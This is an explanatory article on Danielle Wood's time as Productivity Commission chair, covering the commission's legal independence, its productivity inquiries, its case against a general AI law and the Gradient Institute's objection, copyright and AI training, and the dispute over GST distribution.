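The New Daily reported that the shadow treasurer, Angus Taylor, said he had great respect for Wood but questioned her appointment because the government had only recently put her on the expert panel for its competition review. He said the appointment showed the "mayhem" in the government's competition policy. Wood ended up doing both jobs.

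Chalmers wanted a different kind of commission as well as a new chair. When he announced Barrett's appointment in July, he spoke of "renewing and refocusing and revitalising" it, according to a transcript from the Australian Treasury (2023). In September he said he looked forward to working with Wood to "renew, refocus and renovate" it, but the September announcement gave no details. The plan was part of a wider overhaul of Australia's economic institutions, which had begun with a decision to give the Reserve Bank separate boards for setting interest rates and running the bank.

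Chalmers said the new chair's task would be to kickstart productivity growth, which had been slower in the ten years to 2020 than in any other decade of the previous 60 years. He blamed this partly on global conditions and partly on a "wasted decade" of missed opportunities in Australia.

### The chair's legal protections

The governor-general appoints the chair under the *Productivity Commission Act 1998* and must be satisfied that the person has relevant qualifications and experience. Because the governor-general acts on the advice of ministers, the government in effect makes the choice. The 2015 version of the Act does not require an advertisement, an interview panel or a vote in Parliament. A term can last up to five years, and the government can renew it.

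Removing a chair is much harder than appointing one, because the Act allows it only on specific grounds. The governor-general may dismiss a chair for misbehaviour or for physical or mental incapacity. The governor-general must dismiss a chair who goes bankrupt, takes paid outside work without the minister's consent or, without a reasonable excuse, fails to disclose financial interests or is absent for 14 days in a row. A few similar grounds also apply, such as missing three consecutive meetings. A treasurer who dislikes a report therefore can't sack the chair for publishing it, and can't cut the chair's pay either, because a separate tribunal sets it.

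The government still has ways to put pressure on the commission. It can decline to reappoint the chair, and it chooses the other 4 to 11 commissioners. Decisions at the commission's meetings need a majority of the commissioners present, although the chair has a casting vote. The treasurer can also withdraw an inquiry at any time before receiving the report, and can tell the commission in writing to consider extra matters in its work.

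But the chair has some freedom to set the agenda. The commission can start research without a request from the treasurer, and the chair decides which commissioners work on each inquiry. These powers and the limits on dismissal gave Wood room to disagree with the government in public, as she later did.

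## Work as chair: AI regulation, tax sharing and independence from government

Wood gave the speech *Purity, pragmatism, and plenty of grey* at Adelaide University on 9 February 2026, just over two years into the job. In it, she explained how she thinks the commission should use its independence (Wood, 2026).

Wood wants the commission to recommend both the best policy and the best one that a government might accept. An idea that is politically hopeless today may be possible later. A tax review recommended a goods and services tax in 1975, for example, and Australia got one in 2000. But if the commission only backed policies that the government had ruled out, it would miss chances to improve the ones already in place. On climate, it still says a single carbon price would be the cheapest way to cut emissions, but it also suggests improvements to the mix of schemes that governments have adopted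 instead. It takes the emissions targets as given. Some critics wanted it to campaign against climate policy altogether, which Wood called "unserious and unhelpful".

Critics had complained that the commission neglected industrial relations, the cost of the climate transition and fuel tax credits. Wood replied that only a "crazy brave and probably short-lived" commission would use its research powers on the most charged political issues. When the commission chooses its own research, it looks for big questions that suit its methods and that other groups aren't already answering.

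Wood is much less cautious about publicity. A former commissioner told her they liked to be on a plane when a report came out, to avoid journalists' calls. In 2025 the commission published 16 opinion articles and counted 13,000 media mentions. Wood won't comment on issues the commission hasn't studied, but she sometimes joins a current debate on one it has. She did so over Future Made in Australia, the government's industry policy, when the commission warned about the costs and risks of government support for industry.

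### The five productivity inquiries

In December 2024 Chalmers asked the commission for five reports on raising productivity. They covered business investment and competition, workforce skills, data and digital technology, care services, and the move to net zero emissions.

Wood presented the draft recommendations at the National Press Club on 18 August 2025, the day before politicians, unions and business groups began a three-day meeting on economic reform. In *Growth mindset*, Wood (2025) said productivity had grown over the past decade at less than a quarter of its 60-year average. She thought no single reform could fix that, so governments would need to make many smaller ones and weigh the effect on growth in every decision.

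The commission's boldest proposal was to cut the company tax rate to 20 per cent for companies with turnover below $1 billion and recover the money with a new 5 per cent tax on the cash flow of all companies. The largest companies would pay the new tax without getting the lower rate. A business that buys a $1 million machine deducts the cost over several years under an ordinary company tax, but under a cashflow tax it deducts the whole amount in the first year, which can save it $50,000 that year. The commission estimated that the proposal would increase investment by $7.4 billion and GDP by $14.6 billion.

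The economist Richard Holden said that attempting the reform without a net cost to the budget was "borderline-impossible and extremely silly". Wood answered in February that most of the suggested alternatives would cost at least $10 billion. The political journalist Michelle Grattan (2026) wrote in *Pragmatism holds Albanese to bad GST carve up* that the government did not adopt the tax plan but took up some other recommendations, particularly on reducing regulation. In the 2026 budget, the government also agreed to explore providing free curriculum materials to schools, which the commission had recommended.

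### The case against a general AI law

Wood expected more from data and digital technology than from the other four subjects. She argued at the Press Club that the risks of AI are "mainly existing risks". AI may make it cheaper and faster to defraud people or discriminate against them, but fraud and discrimination are already illegal, and product safety law already covers dangerous goods. She wanted the government to look urgently for harms that existing laws miss and amend those laws, rather than write a broad new law for the technology. She said broad technology regulation had reduced innovation, digital jobs and investment overseas. She footnoted most of the figures in the speech but gave no source for that claim.

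The commission had set out the method two weeks earlier in its interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). Reviewers would work out how much risk each use of AI added compared with the status quo, then check whether existing law covered that risk, perhaps with better guidance or enforcement. If it did not, they would suggest changes to the law. The commission accepted AI-specific rules only as a "last resort", where the existing framework could not be adapted and a technology-neutral rule was not feasible.

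Suppose an employer's recruitment software marks down older applicants. Age discrimination law already prohibits this, so the regulator may only need to explain how the law applies to software. But an applicant who doesn't know that software made the decision can't easily complain. A reviewer might recommend that employers disclose all automated decisions, whether the software uses AI or a simple scoring formula. The commission would consider an AI-specific rule only if this broader rule would not work.

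The government had instead proposed ten "mandatory guardrails", which would impose binding duties on anyone developing or using AI in high-risk settings. The commission recommended pausing work on them until the reviews were complete. Even then, it said, they should apply only to harms that neither existing law nor a new technology-neutral rule could deal with.

Unions instead wanted a standalone AI Act and protection against job losses, according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. Commissioner Stephen King defended the draft, saying economy-wide rules aimed at AI could leave Australia "behind the curve".

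### The $116 billion estimate

Wood supported her argument with an estimate that AI would add $116 billion to the economy over the next decade. Pollock (2025) outlines the calculation in *Productivity Commission calls for less regulation to drive AI adoption*. The commission thought AI was likely to raise multifactor productivity, which is output from a given amount of labour and capital together, by more than 2.3 per cent over ten years. It estimated that this would raise labour productivity, or output per hour worked, by about 4.3 per cent. Labour productivity normally rises more because businesses invest in more equipment when equipment becomes more productive, which gives each worker more of it to use.

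The $116 billion appears to be the yearly gain once AI has had its full effect, although the phrase "over the next decade" makes it sound like a ten-year total. Australia produces about $2,700 billion of goods and services a year, and 4.3 per cent of that is $116 billion. Divided among about 27 million people, that is the $4,300 each that Wood quoted.

The 2.3 per cent estimate is the least certain number, because everything else follows from it. In the Australian Greens' *Productivity report fails community and culture by listening only to big business* (2025), Senator David Shoebridge called the projections "overly optimistic" and accused the commission of using them to avoid proper AI rules. Wood called the estimate "pretty conservative" in *Foundations for a flourishing Australia* in June 2026 (Wood, 2026). It was based on AI improving how people produce today's goods and services, and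 the gain could be larger if AI also sped up innovation. She put the gain at about 0.4 per cent a year, which would more than double Australia's recent productivity growth of 0.3 per cent.

Her reason for calling the estimate conservative is good, but it is weak evidence against the guardrails. The estimate measures what AI might add to the economy, not how much of that the guardrails would prevent.

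### The Gradient Institute's objection

The Gradient Institute, an Australian non-profit that researches AI safety, objected to the commission's method itself. In its submission, *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025), it said the draft recommendations would read just as well if the word "AI" were replaced with the name of a new form of transport. They were, it said, standard good practice for a technology that people understood and whose abilities stayed fixed.

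The institute argued that a gap analysis would work less well for the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, which may change a great deal before reviewers finish it. Reviewers would examine one use at a time, but people keep finding uses that nobody anticipated. Reviewers would also have to judge the risks of systems whose internal workings even the developers understand poorly. The institute cited as evidence the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, which described future progress as possibly "anything from slow to extremely rapid". It therefore thought that the commission, in recommending a pause on the guardrails, had assumed but not shown that waiting was safe.

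But the institute did not ask for broad mandatory rules straight away either. It mainly asked for a national body to study AI's capabilities and risks, so that the government could act quickly if needed. Wood could accept such a body and still argue for using existing law. She and the institute mainly disagree about how much risk to accept in the meantime.

In its final report, released on 19 December 2025, the commission still treated AI-specific regulation as a last resort, according to Mallesons' *Productivity Commission releases final report into Harnessing Data and Digital Technologies*.

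King made the case again the following July in an article under his own name, *On AI, Australia is finally asking the right questions* (King, 2026). He argued that people could misuse AI almost anywhere, so every regulator and every law had to be ready, and he called it naïve to try to cover all the harms and benefits in a single set of laws. This is a reasonable argument against one big AI law, but it doesn't answer the institute's point about speed. King added that the US government had recently limited access to the most advanced AI models, which raised trade and security issues for Australia. A review of individual uses of AI could easily have missed that problem. He proposed that Australia make agreements with friendly countries on the standards and availability of models.

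### Copyright and AI training

The interim report also raised the question of whether AI companies should be able to train their models on copyrighted work without permission, which Wood left out of her prepared Press Club speech. Australian law already has "fair dealing" exceptions for purposes such as research, news and satire. The commission asked for views on adding one for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. It had previously favoured a broader, American-style "fair use" rule.

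Musicians' groups thought the question itself showed a preference for weakening copyright. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, immediately said that the government had no plans to change the law. The government ruled out the exception in October 2025, as the law firm Simpsons explains.

In its final report the commission did not recommend an exception, but proposed that the government monitor the issue for three years. According to the Copyright Agency's *Productivity Commission reports released* (2025), the monitoring would cover the market for licences to use open-web material, creators' royalty income, and the limits that overseas courts set on similar exceptions. The change fits Wood's view that the commission shouldn't spend its effort only on policies the government has already rejected. King gave a different reason in July 2026, saying that overseas exceptions were the subject of so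 many lawsuits that they were unlikely to give technology companies the clarity they wanted.

### What the government did about AI

The government moved towards the commission's approach before the final report came out. In August 2025 Chalmers said he wanted to "chart a middle course" on AI, which he described as consistent with the interim report. In its National AI Plan in December, the government committed itself to using existing laws and regulators, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* explains. This was a move away from the mandatory guardrails. But a researcher quoted by the science news service Scimex (2025) wanted stronger regulation to protect workers from AI monitoring.

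The commission may have persuaded ministers, or it may have given them good arguments for something they already wanted to do. Chalmers's quick welcome makes the second possibility plausible.

The government also created an AI Safety Institute, which has begun testing the most advanced systems. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the institute has completed a project with the Gradient Institute on the risks that arise when several AI systems interact. The new institute is similar to the national body the Gradient Institute had asked for, but the government did not return to the guardrails.

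In July 2026 the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a more active policy in *AI in Australia's interests*. He promised mandatory national standards for large AI data centres, with legislation early in 2027. Their owners would have to underwrite new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid and put at least as much energy into it as they take out. He also set up an Office of AI in his department. But he said the government would not try to legislate for every possible risk, which is close to Wood's position.

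King supported the data centre standards, provided they were not so burdensome that they drove investment away. The commission had advised waiting on copyright, but Albanese promised that the law would guarantee artists control over the use of their work in AI training, including the price, and called anything less "theft".

Parliament appointed a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) lists copyright, consumer protection, national security and deepfakes among the areas where AI-specific changes to the law are possible. So some AI-specific law looks likely, even though the government has avoided a general AI Act.

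Wood was still optimistic in her June 2026 speech. She said the risks and uncertainties of AI were "real" but hoped it would bring "a new era of productivity growth and abundance". She was more worried that Australian businesses were adopting it more slowly than those in the United States, Britain and Germany. She did not discuss catastrophic risks, such as people losing control of advanced AI, in that speech, in her February speech or at the Press Club. She left room for new risks by saying AI's risks were "mainly" existing ones, but did not explain in these speeches what the new ones might be or how the government should prepare for them.

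### The dispute over GST

The government rejected the commission's advice on tax sharing almost at once. The federal government collects the goods and services tax (GST) and divides the revenue among the states and territories. Before 2018 it gave more per person to those that were less able to raise their own money or had higher costs, so that all could provide similar services. Western Australia, which earns large royalties from mining, received much less than an equal share.

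In 2018 Scott Morrison's Coalition government introduced a rule that no state can receive less GST per person than New South Wales or Victoria, whichever is in the stronger financial position. So far only Western Australia has benefited.

An invented example shows why the floor is expensive. Three states with equal populations share $300. To provide similar services, A, a mining state, needs $10, B needs $100 and C needs $190. Under the new rule, A must get at least as much as B, while C still gets $90 more than B because its needs are greater. A and B therefore get $70 each and C gets $160, which leaves A with $60 more than it needs and B and C each $30 short. If the federal government promises that no state will be worse off, it has to add $60, and this amount grows as A becomes richer.

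The federal government made such a promise to the other states. The Productivity Commission's *GST distribution reforms* (2026), an interim report released on 14 August, put the total cost at almost $23 billion by 2024-25, compared with an original forecast of about $5 billion. In 2024-25 Western Australia's GST covered 113 per cent of its assessed needs, while the other states' covered 98 per cent. Raising the others to the same financial capacity would have cost another $47 billion that year. The commission recommended moving back towards the old system, with some targeted changes.

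The economist Robert Breunig agreed. In *'A costly mistake'* (2026), he called the 2018 changes bad policy and wanted the government to unwind them as soon as possible. The New South Wales treasurer, Daniel Mookhey, argued at a commission hearing in September that a "powerhouse economy" should not need a privileged place in the federation, according to The Queenslander's *GST revolt continues with treasurer's 'privilege' claim* (2026).

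Albanese said Western Australia would keep its share for as long as he was prime minister. He also dismissed the report as the "economic rationalist view of the world" that people should expect from the commission. In Australia, "economic rationalist" is usually a critical term for someone who puts free markets ahead of social goals. The label doesn't fit this report well, because one of the commission's objections was that the states no longer had a similar capacity to provide services.

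Michelle Grattan gave a simpler explanation for his position, which was that Labor held 11 of Western Australia's 16 federal seats and the Liberals needed to win some back. She also noted that legislation had required the review, so Albanese was misleading people when he said the Morrison government had commissioned it.

The inquiry's main public voices were Wood's deputy, Alex Robson, who presented the findings, and the commissioner Angela Jackson, who defended them on television after Albanese's criticism. Submissions on the interim report closed on 30 September, with a final report to follow.

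### Is the commission selectively silent?

Richard Denniss, co-chief executive of the Australia Institute, a think tank, has called for the government to abolish the commission. He still defended it over the GST in The Point, saying Albanese had attacked it for an opinion that every economist he knew shared. But he thought it should have spoken up in 2018, when the Morrison government made a deal that went further and cost more than the commission had recommended.

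Denniss also accused the commission of going easy on the mining industry. He wrote that Wood had worried about fossil fuel subsidies at the Grattan Institute but had not found one worth the commission's attention since taking a government-funded job.

That last claim is too strong. Wood said in February that the commission's net zero report had recommended reducing fuel tax credits for heavy vehicles. These credits refund fuel tax to businesses, and critics commonly call them a fossil fuel subsidy. His complaint about the GST deal applies mostly to the years before Wood became chair in late 2023.

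Denniss's criticism of the commission's general caution is better supported, because Wood has openly defended avoiding the most politically charged research. Her reasoning is practical, since the government sets the commission's budget and appoints its members. But it means the public can't assume the commission sees no problem with a subject just because it hasn't commented on it. The commission was also freer to speak on the GST in 2026 because the law had required it to examine the question.

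On 23 September 2026 Wood gave a lecture for the Centre for Public Integrity, a group that campaigns against corruption. In *Growing trust and trusting growth*, Wood (2026) returned to a subject she had worked on at Grattan but treated it as a question about economic growth. She argued that corruption works like an unpredictable tax on business and rewards companies for building connections in government instead of improving their products. One of her examples was China, where public research subsidies produced more patents after an anti-corruption campaign.

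She then argued more broadly that when people distrust the government, it finds reforms harder to pass, so the economy grows more slowly and people trust the government even less. To break this cycle, she asked politicians and commentators to deliver what they promise, be honest about trade-offs and stop denigrating public institutions. The commission's summary of the lecture doesn't mention Albanese, but he had made his "economic rationalist" remark only a few weeks earlier.
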